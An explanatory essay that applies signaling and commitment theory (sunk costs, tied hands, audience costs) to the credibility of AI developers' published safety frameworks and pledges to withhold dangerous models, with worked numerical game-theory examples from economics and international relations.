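# Tied hands, sunk costs and audience costs in AI safety commitments

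## Why is a promise hard to believe, and what can make it believable?

In economics and international relations, a credible commitment is a promise or threat that other people have good reason to expect the speaker to carry out. Scholars developed the theory from the 1950s on, mostly with wage bargaining, nuclear deterrence, hiring and monetary policy in mind. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now raise the same problem. Several have publicly promised to hold back a model if it turns out to be dangerous, and governments, customers, staff and rival firms have to decide how far to trust those promises.

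For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Suppose a new model reaches the threshold but is otherwise ready to sell, a competitor has just released something similar, and the evidence of danger is strong but open to argument. Outsiders have to guess long in advance whether OpenAI would hold the model back, with little more than the text to go on.

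A safety framework, such as OpenAI's, is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The research organization METR introduced the concept in 2023 and dates the first framework to September of that year. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at an international summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Six companies that had signed up in Seoul or later, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

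Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or risk appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gives an example. The commitment applies if a model reaches a tripwire capability, in this case advising a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. Companies can adopt such a rule voluntarily, and regulators could enforce it.

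OpenAI's promise could fail in two ways. OpenAI might never have meant it, or it might mean it today but face different incentives when the test result comes in. The economist Thomas Schelling described both possibilities in war in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He observed that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make sincere threats but change their minds "when the chips were down". Similarly, a friend who promises to help you move house on Saturday may never have intended to come, or may have intended to until somebody gave him concert tickets on Friday night. Even proof that he meant his promise when he made it wouldn't show that he would keep it.

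### Hidden intentions

In game theory, a sender's type is the hidden intention or motive that the receiver tries to infer. An honest used-car dealer and a crooked one are two types, and both will tell you that the car runs beautifully. Their claim is cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or going back on. Cheap talk can still be informative when nobody gains by lying, as when two friends tell each other which café they are heading for, but not when every type wants the listener to believe the same thing.

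In pooling, different types act alike. Nearly every job applicant claims to be hard-working, so an employer learns nothing from the claim. In separation, the types act differently and so reveal themselves. Supporters who go to every match buy a season ticket and people who go twice a year do not, so the club can tell them apart. Separation usually comes from a costly signal, an action or statement that informs others because someone who did not mean it would find it too costly.

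Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the idea its standard form. An employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Suppose half the applicants have a productivity of 1 and half have a productivity of 2, and the employer pays people what it believes they are worth. Education doesn't raise productivity in this model, but a level of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2. Now suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else.

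- The less productive stay out if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means that y\* is above 1.
- The more productive go in if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means that y\* is below 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups and confirms the employer's belief. At 1.5, the more productive applicant keeps 1.25 after a cost of 0.75, which is more than the 1 available without meeting the requirement. The less productive applicant would keep only 0.5, and so doesn't meet it. The employer can't tell the groups apart if the requirement is 0.8, because everyone meets it, or if it is 2.5, because nobody does.

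A signal can distinguish the two groups only if it costs them different amounts. If it cost both the same, Spence noted, everyone would respond to the offered wages in the same way. The cost of signaling is also a real loss. With no signaling, everyone in this example would earn the average of 1.5, and both groups end up with less than that, after signaling costs, when they separate at y\* = 1.5.

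Spence assumes that job seekers enter the market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signaling. The cost of the signal makes it credible instead. This assumption fits AI developers badly, because OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly release models to much the same audience. They therefore have reputations to lose, which gives even a bare statement some chance of being believed, provided that people notice when a developer breaks its word and hold it against the company.

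### Incentives that change

Even if the outsider could establish that OpenAI's managers are sincere, that would not be enough to make their promise believable. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows why, using examples from economic policy. In one, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and announces that it will construct no dams or levees there. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the best thing to do. Builders can foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers follow with the dams. Patents have the same structure, because a government wants inventors to expect a monopoly, but once the invention exists the public would do better without one.

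A sincere promise can be hard to believe because keeping it may no longer be in the promiser's interest later. This problem is called time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, people's choices in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period takes those choices as given and chooses the best policy from there. To find the best plan at the start, the policymaker must also account for how the later policy influences the earlier choices. The two plans coincide only if that influence is zero or makes no difference to welfare.

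A promise can be hard to believe even when the policymaker making it is honest and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stressed that their policymaker considers the whole future, but no mechanism makes later policymakers care about expectations that people formed earlier. The freedom to break the promise also leaves the promiser worse off. In their inflation example, a government free to do what seems best each year ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment than one compelled to keep prices stable.

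A safety promise can fail in the same way. Researchers may join a company because it promised restraint, and legislators may hold off on regulating it for the same reason. By the time a model crosses the threshold set in the promise, the company has already received those benefits and only has to decide whether to give up the revenue.

People can make a promise more believable by changing their later incentives in advance. The main source for this idea is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It argues that bargainers can sometimes limit what an opponent does by first giving up some of their own freedom to act. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book on game theory, then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military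 negotiations.

Schelling's example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying "not a cent more" is useless, since the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him, so his claim has become true and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet. Schelling also saw that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, so a penalty is binding only to the extent that the person entitled to collect it refuses to waive it.

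The same device has a friendlier use, which is to make a promise believable. Textbooks say that corporations have the right to sue and also the "right" to be sued. The second right helps a company because nobody would lend to it otherwise. Schelling contrasted this with a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence in return. The deal fails because the prisoner has no way to make himself keep quiet once he is free.

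When no court will enforce a promise, the speaker can sometimes pledge their reputation instead. Schelling said this requires both the pledge and the eventual conduct to be public. In discussing threats, he also warned that any visible loophole weakens the commitment, and advised leaving as little as possible to judgment when the time comes to act.

### Acts that do both jobs

Signaling addresses doubt about a company's intentions, while commitment addresses doubt about its later incentives. A company that spent a large sum solely to prove its sincerity might convince everyone and still find two years later that breaking its promise was profitable. If the penalty for breaking the promise is heavy enough, even a cynical management would comply, so outsiders no longer need to know what the company intends.

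Many acts both reveal an intention and give the actor a reason to carry it out. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an army that had planned to run would not have burned it. Schelling wrote that the United States gives up options in this way "not just to display our intentions but to adopt those intentions". Similarly, a product warranty costs the maker of a sturdy machine little and the maker of a shoddy one a lot, so offering one is evidence of quality, and it also gives the maker a reason to keep building well. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces the theory of such arrangements to a 1976 paper by Spence, who distinguished a signal that costs the seller something whatever the buyer does from a "contingent contract", whose terms take effect once the buyer can observe the quality. The political scientist James Fearon brought this distinction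 into international relations in 1997, calling the two types "sinking costs" and "tying hands" respectively.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, combined the two in one model. A country may join a body such as the World Trade Organization, and a partner then decides whether to cooperate with it. Reliable countries gain a lot from lasting cooperation, and unreliable ones gain less. In an invented example, cheating a cooperative partner brings a country 10, while keeping the agreement brings a reliable country 6 and an unreliable one 2. Without a penalty, both cheat. If the institution imposes a penalty of 5, cheating brings only 5, so the reliable country keeps the agreement but the unreliable one still cheats. Because joining requires no sacrifice, both join, and the partner can't tell from membership which kind it faces. If betrayal would hurt the partner as much as cooperation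 would help it, the partner should cooperate only when it thinks the newcomer is more likely reliable than not.

If there is now a fee of 5.5 to join, the reliable country comes out 0.5 ahead and pays it. The unreliable one would lose 0.5 and stays away, so the partner can trust any country that joins. At a fee of 3, unreliable countries would join at least some of the time, and at a fee of 7 nobody would. Only a fee between 5 and 6 separates the two types, but that range widens as the fine grows. With a fine of 7, any fee from just above 3 to just below 6 works. With a fine above 8, the unreliable country also keeps its word, so no fee is necessary.

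Real institutions are seldom strong enough to hold every member to its word. Martin cites a 2003 finding that members of military alliances go back on their commitments in wartime about 25 percent of the time, and therefore treats institutions as "weak commitment" devices, which bind only some members. A partner still needs to know which kind of member it is dealing with, so both doubts matter.

If-then safety commitments are hard to believe because of their timing. The Carnegie Endowment primer counts it as an advantage that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off can sign up, since they expect to do little beyond running tests. This helps build agreement, but a developer with no intention of stopping can sign just as easily, so signing doesn't distinguish it from a developer that would stop. This is called pooling. Keeping the commitment becomes hard later, when the company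 has a highly capable model and strong commercial reasons to release it.

A company may also change its promise before the time comes to keep it. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025 allow for revision, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023. Revision can be reasonable, because the science of testing for dangerous capabilities is young, but the right to revise is also the kind of option that Schelling thought a committed party should give up. Outsiders also can't easily tell when a developer has broken its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the policies of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. Five large developers have since published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety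 Index Summer 2026* (2026) still describes them as having "weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

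## How do tying hands and sinking costs work?

A cost makes a threat or promise credible, and that cost can come at different times. Suppose a government wants a rival to believe that it will defend a remote island. It can hold a naval exercise there, or its president can vow on television never to let the island fall. The government spends the money for the exercise whatever the rival does next. The speech harms the president only if the rival lands troops and he lets them stay.

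In the terms of Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the exercise sinks costs, while the speech ties hands by creating a cost that the government bears only if it breaks its word.

### Where the cost of backing down comes from

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, had already modeled the cost of backing down after such a speech. He treated an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, the penalty that observers impose on someone who publicly commits and then retreats. Here the observers are the leader's own citizens, and the penalty grows as the confrontation goes on. A president who backs down after two months of speeches may lose the next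 election, while backing down after a day would do little damage.

Rising audience costs help the two leaders judge each other's resolve. A leader who never meant to fight wants to back down early, before these costs grow, so each day he stays in the crisis is evidence that he is serious. If both stay in long enough, each reaches a point where he would rather fight than back down. As Slantchev (2005) notes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, leaders incur these costs only if they back down, but their willingness to risk locking themselves in can still reveal their resolve.

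In Fearon's model, military strength and stakes that everyone can observe don't directly affect who backs down once a crisis has begun, because both leaders have already allowed for them when deciding whether to enter it. The leader whose audience can punish him more is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audiences than dictatorships, and therefore to signal their intentions more clearly. He thought this might make democracies less afraid of one another.

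James Fearon's 1997 article used a game for each signal to compare tying hands, through audience costs, with sinking costs. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, leaders never bluff with either signal, meaning they never send it and then back down when a rival challenges them. Leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although the ability to tie hands creates a greater risk of war.

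Both results seem odd at first, because bluffing seems fairly common in real crises and it isn't obvious why leaders would do better with a method that leads to more wars. A compact numerical version of the model makes it easier to see where each result comes from and when it fails.

### The payoffs

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a defender holds something a challenger wants, such as the island. The defender first chooses a signal of size s, which can be zero. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the challenger attacks, the defender either fights or backs down.

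The value of the island to the defender is ω. A strong defender values it at ωH and a weak one at the lower figure ωL. Only the defender knows which it is, so this is its type. It would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost it c_d, so a war is worth p × ω − c_d. Backing down without having sent a signal is worth 0. The two kinds of signal then give the defender these payoffs:

| What happens | Signal is a sunk cost | Signal is an audience cost |
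|---|---|---|
| The challenger stays away | ω − s | ω |
| The challenger attacks and the defender fights | p × ω − c_d − s | p × ω − c_d |
| The challenger attacks and the defender backs down | −s | −s |

The defender subtracts a sunk cost in every row, so the cost doesn't affect its later choice between fighting and backing down. Slantchev therefore describes the function of sunk costs as purely informational, meaning that they can show that a government is resolved but cannot make it resolved. The defender subtracts an audience cost only in the bottom row, so this cost makes backing down worse without changing the other outcomes.

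Sawada and colleagues illustrate the model with ωL = 0.8, ωH = 3, p = 0.6 and c_d = 1.5. War is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to the strong type, and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to the weak type. If a challenger attacks and no signal has changed the stakes, the strong type fights and the weak type backs down.

Challengers also differ in how much they want the island, and each knows its own valuation privately. A challenger wins a war with probability 0.4 and loses 0.4 by fighting, so attacking a defender who is certain to fight makes sense only if the challenger values the island at more than 1. F1 is the probability that a challenger will stay away if it is sure that the defender would fight, so the probability that it will attack anyway is 1 − F1. F1 is 0.4 if challengers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5, and two-thirds if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. Every challenger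 attacks a defender who is certain to back down.

Being left alone is worth more to the strong type than to the weak type. The strong type keeps an island worth 3 instead of fighting a war worth only 0.3, a gain of 2.7. The weak type gains 0.8, because it would surrender the island if challenged and get 0. In Spence's job market, education separated the two groups because it cost them different amounts. Here a naval exercise costs both types the same, but it can separate them because the strong type gains more from being left alone.

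### Three thresholds

Suppose first that F1 is 0.4, so 60 percent of challengers will attack whatever they believe about the defender. A weak defender who sends no signal gets 0, because every challenger attacks and the defender backs down. The signal therefore stops a weak defender from imitating a strong one only if imitation would get it no more than 0.

A weak imitator incurs the sunk cost s for certain and keeps the island with probability F1. Its payoff is F1 × ωL − s, which is zero or less once s reaches F1 × ωL, or 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The strong type would accept a sunk cost of up to 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 to show that it is strong. Any sunk cost between 0.32 and 1.08 could therefore separate the types. The strong type does best with the smallest, which gives it a payoff of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.32 = 1.06.

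With an audience cost, the weak imitator loses s only if a challenger attacks and it backs down. Its payoff is F1 × ωL − (1 − F1) × s, so imitation stops being worthwhile once s reaches F1/(1 − F1) × ωL, or about 0.53. This is higher than the 0.32 for sunk costs because challengers attack an imitator only 60 percent of the time. The average cost of bluffing is the same under both methods, since 60 percent of 0.53 is 0.32. But the strong type never incurs the audience cost, because it fights when challenged, so it nets 1.38 by tying hands, compared with 1.06 by sinking costs.

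Fearon's result about average payoffs follows from who bears each cost. Honest defenders must incur a sunk cost for it to deter bluffers, whereas an audience cost would fall only on bluffers, and nobody incurs it when it is high enough to deter them all.

An audience cost can also be high enough that even the weak type would fight. Backing down gives the weak type −s and war gives it −1.02, so it prefers war once s exceeds c_d − p × ωL, which is 1.02. The challenger would then face a defender as willing to fight as a strong one. But the weak type does not want to create a cost that high. With F1 at 0.4, it would keep the island 40 percent of the time and have to fight a losing war otherwise, for a payoff of 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.02 = −0.29. It would rather send no signal and get 0, so the types separate.

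If F1 is instead two-thirds, only one challenger in three can't be deterred. Binding itself then gives the weak type 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 1.02 = 0.19, which is better than 0. The audience cost needed to stop a bluffer rises to 1.6, because bluffers face an attack less often, but this threshold has no effect. At any audience cost above 1.02, a weak defender who makes the speech will fight, so it is no longer bluffing. Both types therefore commit themselves, and the challenger can't tell them apart but doesn't need to, because either would fight.

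The table compares the two cases when the defender can make the cost as large as it likes. The chances of war apply when half of all defenders are strong.

| | F1 = 0.4 | F1 = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost that stops imitation | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Audience cost that stops imitation | 0.53 | 1.60 |
| Audience cost that makes the weak type fight | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| What audience costs do | separate the types | bind the weak type |
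| Strong type's payoff: sinking costs / tying hands | 1.06 / 1.38 | 1.57 / 2.10 |
| Weak type's payoff: sinking costs / tying hands | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.19 |
| Chance of war: sinking costs / tying hands | 30% / 30% | 17% / 33% |

The bottom row qualifies Fearon's second result. When audience costs separate the types, tying hands leads to no more war than sinking costs does. In that case, war breaks out only when a strong defender meets a challenger who won't be deterred. Tying hands raises the risk of war when weak defenders bind themselves, because they then fight wars they would otherwise have avoided by giving way. In the right-hand column, this doubles the chance of war.

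Weak defenders accept that danger because deterrence usually works and they gain on average. But the table shows only the defender's payoffs. Sawada and colleagues point out that a defender may not account for all the costs of war, so the best method for the defender may not be the best for everybody.

### Audience costs that are too small

Leaders in Fearon's model don't bluff, because challengers draw sensible conclusions from unusually large signals. If some weak defenders start making the same speech as the strong ones, a strong defender can respond with a more binding speech. The challenger will infer that this defender is probably strong, since deterrence is worth 2.7 to the strong type and only 0.8 to the weak, so the strong type has more reason to take the larger risk. Strong defenders can keep making their speeches more binding until the weak ones stop copying them.

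The argument assumes that a leader can always raise the audience cost further. But if the public hardly follows foreign affairs, no speech can expose a president to much of a penalty. Sawada and colleagues therefore cap the audience cost. In their example, F1 is two-thirds and the cap is 0.6, well short of the 1.02 that would make weak defenders fight.

Suppose again that half of all defenders are strong. If no weak defender bluffed, challengers would trust the speech completely, and two-thirds of them would stay away. A bluffer would then get 2/3 × 0.8 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.33, so weak defenders would gain by bluffing. If every weak defender bluffed, challengers would learn nothing from the speech, and too many would attack for bluffing to be worthwhile. In equilibrium, just enough weak defenders bluff that a weak defender does equally well by bluffing or keeping quiet.

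That point can be worked out in three steps.

- If a share F of challengers stays away, bluffing breaks even when F × 0.8 = (1 − F) × 0.6, which makes F equal to 3/7, or about 43 percent.
- A challenger who thinks that the defender is strong with probability μ attacks if the island is worth more to it than 0.4μ/(1 − 0.6μ). For 43 percent to stay away, μ has to be 9/11.
- Since half of the defenders are strong, this requires two out of every nine weak defenders to bluff.

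Out of eighteen defenders, then, all nine strong ones and two of the weak ones make the speech. Because of those two bluffers, the speech deters only 43 percent of challengers, down from 67 percent. Some challengers attack hoping to catch a bluffer but meet a strong defender instead, so the chance of war rises to 29 percent, compared with 17 percent if defenders sink costs. The strong type now gets 1.46 from tying hands, less than the 1.57 it would get by sinking costs.

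Bluffing becomes universal if strong defenders are common enough. Above a share of 9/11, or about 82 percent, every weak defender makes the speech, because challengers are inclined to give any defender the benefit of the doubt. This is pooling, and the speech no longer carries any information. (In some such cases the defender would even gain, on average, from a lower ceiling.)

Audience costs can thus cause additional wars when they are very large, because they lock weak defenders into fighting, and when they are too small, because they leave challengers unsure whom they are facing. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model does not seem to work in every real crisis. One possible explanation is that audience costs have a ceiling, which Sawada and colleagues think may be the more realistic case.

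### Costs paid in installments and costs that come back

Sunk costs and audience costs differ in two respects at once. The sender pays a sunk cost immediately and pays it whatever happens. It pays an audience cost later, and only if it fails to follow through. Quek noticed that these are separate questions, and that answering them separately gives four kinds of costly signal:

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
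|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost | Audience cost (tying hands) |

An installment cost falls due later, whether or not the sender keeps the commitment. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The cost of building the base is sunk, but the United States also has to guard it, staff it and keep the weapons working for as long as it stands. He estimates that upkeep for one such base with twenty warheads costs about $260 million a year. By comparison, the special facilities for storing nuclear weapons at existing airbases cost $384 million in total. A receiver who counted only the construction would miss much of the evidence the base provides about American intentions.

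Because installment costs lie in the future, the receiver has to judge whether the sender will pay them. Sometimes there is little doubt, as when dismantling a base would cost more than running it, but in other cases the sender can stop paying. If everyone expects a government to cancel a program halfway through, planned payments totaling 0.64 will deter imitation no better than a sunk cost of 0.32. The time inconsistency problem then returns, and Quek notes that the sender may have to tie its hands to make the installments believable.

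A reducible cost is one that the sender bears at the start and recovers, in part or whole, only if it keeps the commitment. Quek compares it to packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. Packing is a nuisance, but if you do leave, you would have had to pack anyway. A state can buy weapons early that it would need in a war. It can also build shelters or move civilians away from a border, which makes a war less painful without making victory more likely. A government can recover political costs too. If it raises taxes for defense, it may be unpopular at first, but if war comes, voters may decide that it was right.

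Quek finds several of these costs in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba would be expensive and risky for as long as it lasted, and he warned Americans to expect many months of sacrifice. He also evacuated the families of personnel at the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. This was among the last intelligence the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Other reports arrived at about the same time, including one that American forces were on higher alert, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report mattered. Evacuating families and preparing hospitals would have made a war easier to bear, though they would have done little to help win it.

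To apply Quek's definition to the payoffs above, suppose that F1 is 0.4 and that the defender pays 0.32 at the start and gets all of it back if it fights. A weak bluffer never fights, so it would lose 0.32 for certain and has no reason to imitate the strong type. The strong type recovers the money in the 60 percent of cases where a challenger attacks, so its average payoff is 1.25, between the 1.06 from sinking costs and the 1.38 from tying hands.

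Unlike a sunk cost, a reducible cost can also change what the sender does later, because getting the money back is a reason to fight. A fully recoverable cost above 1.02 would therefore bind the weak type, just as an audience cost of that size would. Quek suggests that reducible costs may communicate resolve with less added risk of war than existing models of military signaling imply, because they need not alter the balance of power. On these figures, that advantage would hold only if the cost stayed below the level that makes weak defenders fight. Quek also tested all four kinds of cost in experiments and found that only reducible costs made a threat more believable even when they were small.

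### Mobilization does two jobs

Real signals seldom fit into one cell of Quek's table. Fearon called sunk costs and tied hands "ideal types" and saw few pure examples of a sunk cost. He had earlier doubted that a rival could learn very much from the expense of calling up troops, since leaders in a crisis rarely seem to worry about the financial cost.

Slantchev objected that this leaves out mobilization's effect on the fighting itself. Governments mobilize mainly to improve their chances of winning. The money is sunk, because the state pays it whatever happens, but better chances of victory make war more attractive compared with backing down. Mobilization therefore also ties hands, even without an audience.

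Suppose a province is worth 2 to a country and a war would cost it 1.5. With a 60 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.6 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the country would back down if pressed. If it mobilizes enough troops to raise its chances to 80 percent, war is worth 0.8 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.1, and it would fight. In Slantchev's model, a side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total forces mobilized. If striking first brings no advantage, a country facing 40 divisions has a 60 percent chance with 60 divisions of its own, but needs 160 for an 80 percent chance. The opponent can then mobilize more troops too.

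This changes several earlier conclusions. Bluffing is possible in equilibrium, so some states may mobilize and still back down if the opponent resists. The states that want the province most are also not always the most likely to go to war for it. Slantchev's 2004 draft of *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* describes a pattern in which states that care little do not mobilize, states that care moderately mobilize and then attack, and states that care most mobilize so heavily that the opponent gives up. A peaceful outcome may therefore require a larger army than a war does.

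Mobilization can also trap both sides into war. The state that holds the province has to decide how many troops to call up without knowing how much its rival wants it. Both sides may end up with enough troops to prefer fighting to surrender but too few to make the other withdraw. They would then go to war even though neither is bluffing or mistaken.

Slantchev's argument also weakens Fearon's claim about democracies. If a state can make its threats credible by purely military means, then a dictator who doesn't answer to voters can too.

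### Choosing the rule before knowing the answer

Sinking costs is expensive because a strong defender has to spend enough to deter a weak one from imitating it. Sawada and colleagues ask what would happen if the defender could commit to a signaling rule before learning whether it was strong or weak. The rule would state which signal each type must send, and the challenger would know the rule. Once the defender learned its type, it would have to send the required signal, but it could still choose to fight or back down if the challenger attacked.

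Under such a rule, the signal no longer has to be large, only visible. A weak defender can't imitate a strong one because the rule assigns it a different action. If the smallest available cost is 0.1, the rule can require strong defenders to sink 0.1 and weak ones to sink nothing. With F1 at 0.4, a strong defender then nets 1.28, compared with 1.06 when it has to sink enough to deter imitation.

The defender can do better still if it expects to be strong. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of turning out strong. Making the strong type pay 0.1 costs 0.08 on average, but making the weak type pay the same amount costs only 0.02. The best rule is then for the weak type to pay and the strong type to do nothing, so spending money shows weakness instead of strength. The switch comes when the probability of being strong passes one-half, because the cheapest rule always makes the less likely type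 pay.

Doctors' offices often work in the same way. If an office has agreed to phone only patients with bad test results, most patients learn that they are well by not getting a call. Calling everyone with good results would convey just as much and take far longer. A patient who didn't know about the arrangement would learn nothing from the silence. Similarly, the rule can reverse the meaning of a signal only if the challenger knows what the defender has committed to.

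A defender who can create audience costs as large as it needs should still tie its hands rather than use the rule, because that deters at least as well without sinking any costs. The rule is more useful when audience costs have a low ceiling. In the earlier example, with F1 at two-thirds, a ceiling of 0.6 and an even chance of being strong or weak, the defender's average payoff across the two types is 0.73 from tying its hands, 0.78 from sinking costs and 1.00 from the rule. Without the ceiling, it would get 1.15 by tying its hands. The chance of war under the rule is 17 percent, the same as with ordinary sunk costs.

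To use such a rule, a defender needs institutions that can hold it to the rule once it knows its type. Being rich gives it no particular advantage, because the best rule always uses the cheapest signal. Sawada and colleagues propose laws that require certain costly actions under certain conditions, and automated systems that carry them out. They point to the American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to preplanned levels of military readiness. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Russians would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert. He also wanted the bombers to stand down as soon as possible, because the alert was using up large quantities of spare parts.

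DEFCON shows that governments can plan costly and visible actions in advance, but it differs considerably from the rule in the model because it responds to the level of threat, which many officials can assess. A signaling rule would have to respond to the government's own willingness to fight, which someone other than the leader would need to be able to measure and act on.

The temptation to cheat also remains. In the version where strong defenders pay 0.1, a weak defender would want to pay it too, to pass for strong. In the reversed version, it would rather not pay. Sawada and colleagues assume that the rule holds regardless. They leave the case where a defender can sometimes change its plan or override the automated system for later work, and also suggest studying what happens when an adversary misreads signals that are too similar.

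## What changes when a company promises restraint?

The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* define a threat as a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against your wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if he complies. By these definitions, a president who vows to defend an island is making a threat, while an AI developer that pledges to withhold a dangerous model is making a promise. AI developers rarely say what they want in return for restraint, but they can hope for customers' trust, easier hiring and lighter regulation.

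A president who threatens a rival never has to fight if the rival believes him and stays away, so the more convincing a threat is, the less often it is tested. A developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model doesn't have this advantage, because convincing people that it would keep the promise doesn't make its next model any less likely to be dangerous. If that model did turn out to be dangerous, keeping the promise would cost the developer money, however well the promise had worked until then.

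### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

In international relations, reassurance means convincing another state that your goals are compatible with its own. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares it with coercive bargaining, in which states try to look more determined to fight over something than they really are. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2005 that a friendly state can always find a signal that sets it apart from a hostile one. On this view, failed reassurance suggests that at least one side is hostile. Yoder thinks honest states often fail to reassure others too, because reassurance faces obstacles that matter much less for threats.

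For safety pledges, the most important difference between a threat and a promise of restraint is that the promise can leave an honest sender worse off. A government that fully intends to defend its island loses nothing by vowing to do so. But a peaceful government that cuts its army to reassure one neighbor is then weaker against all of them. Kydd suggested that leaders could tie their hands by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, and Yoder replies that this would also restrain them against hostile third parties.

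An honest AI developer is in a similar position. Its pledge may oblige it to hold back a model because of a false alarm, or after a rival has released something just as dangerous. The developer would then lose customers for little or no gain in safety, so even an honest one has good reason to prefer a qualified pledge.

A weak promise is harder to interpret than a weak threat. A resolved government loses nothing by making a strong threat, so a weak one suggests that the government isn't resolved. A weak safety promise might come from an opportunist or from an honest company that worries about false alarms and rivals, so opportunists can pass for cautious, honest companies.

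Reassurance is also difficult while the sender is gaining power. In the early 2000s, China cooperated with American-led rules and institutions. Yoder argues that American observers couldn't conclude much from this, because even a hostile China would have cooperated while its economy was still catching up. But growing power makes threats more credible, since a rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing later. A young AI company depends on investors, recruits and the goodwill of regulators, and may need them much less once it is rich. Its good behavior in the early years is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later.

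Even when the sender acts, its motive can be unclear. China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources, military power, shipping or national identity. Only some of these would worry the United States much, so China has an incentive to stress the others whatever its real motive. Similarly, when an AI developer delays a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is worried about safety or the product isn't ready. If it releases a model despite an alarming test result, it can say the test was flawed.

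### When breaking the promise would pay enormously

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case, asking how the United States could promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Such AI might give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They don't claim that this is possible, but a rival that feared such an advantage might attack before the United States gained it.

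A president could tie his hands by making the promise in public. Patell and Guest think the audience costs would probably be too small. American voters might not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Other countries normally punish bad faith in their later dealings, but they might be unable to do this to a country that had outgrown them all. A ruined reputation would still hurt the United States, though probably not enough to make the promise credible on its own.

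Their model shows how large the penalty would have to be. The rival first decides whether to attack, and each side loses c in a war. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive government gains V by exploiting it, while a restrained one gains nothing.

Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that c is 5 and V is 100. A penalty of 100 would make even an aggressive government hold back. Facing any smaller penalty, it would make the promise, wait for the advantage and then break its word. Either way, the promise can't separate the two types, because refusing to make it would bring on a war that both want to avoid. (Patell and Guest find an exception if an aggressive government would rather fight at once than hold the advantage and leave it unused.)

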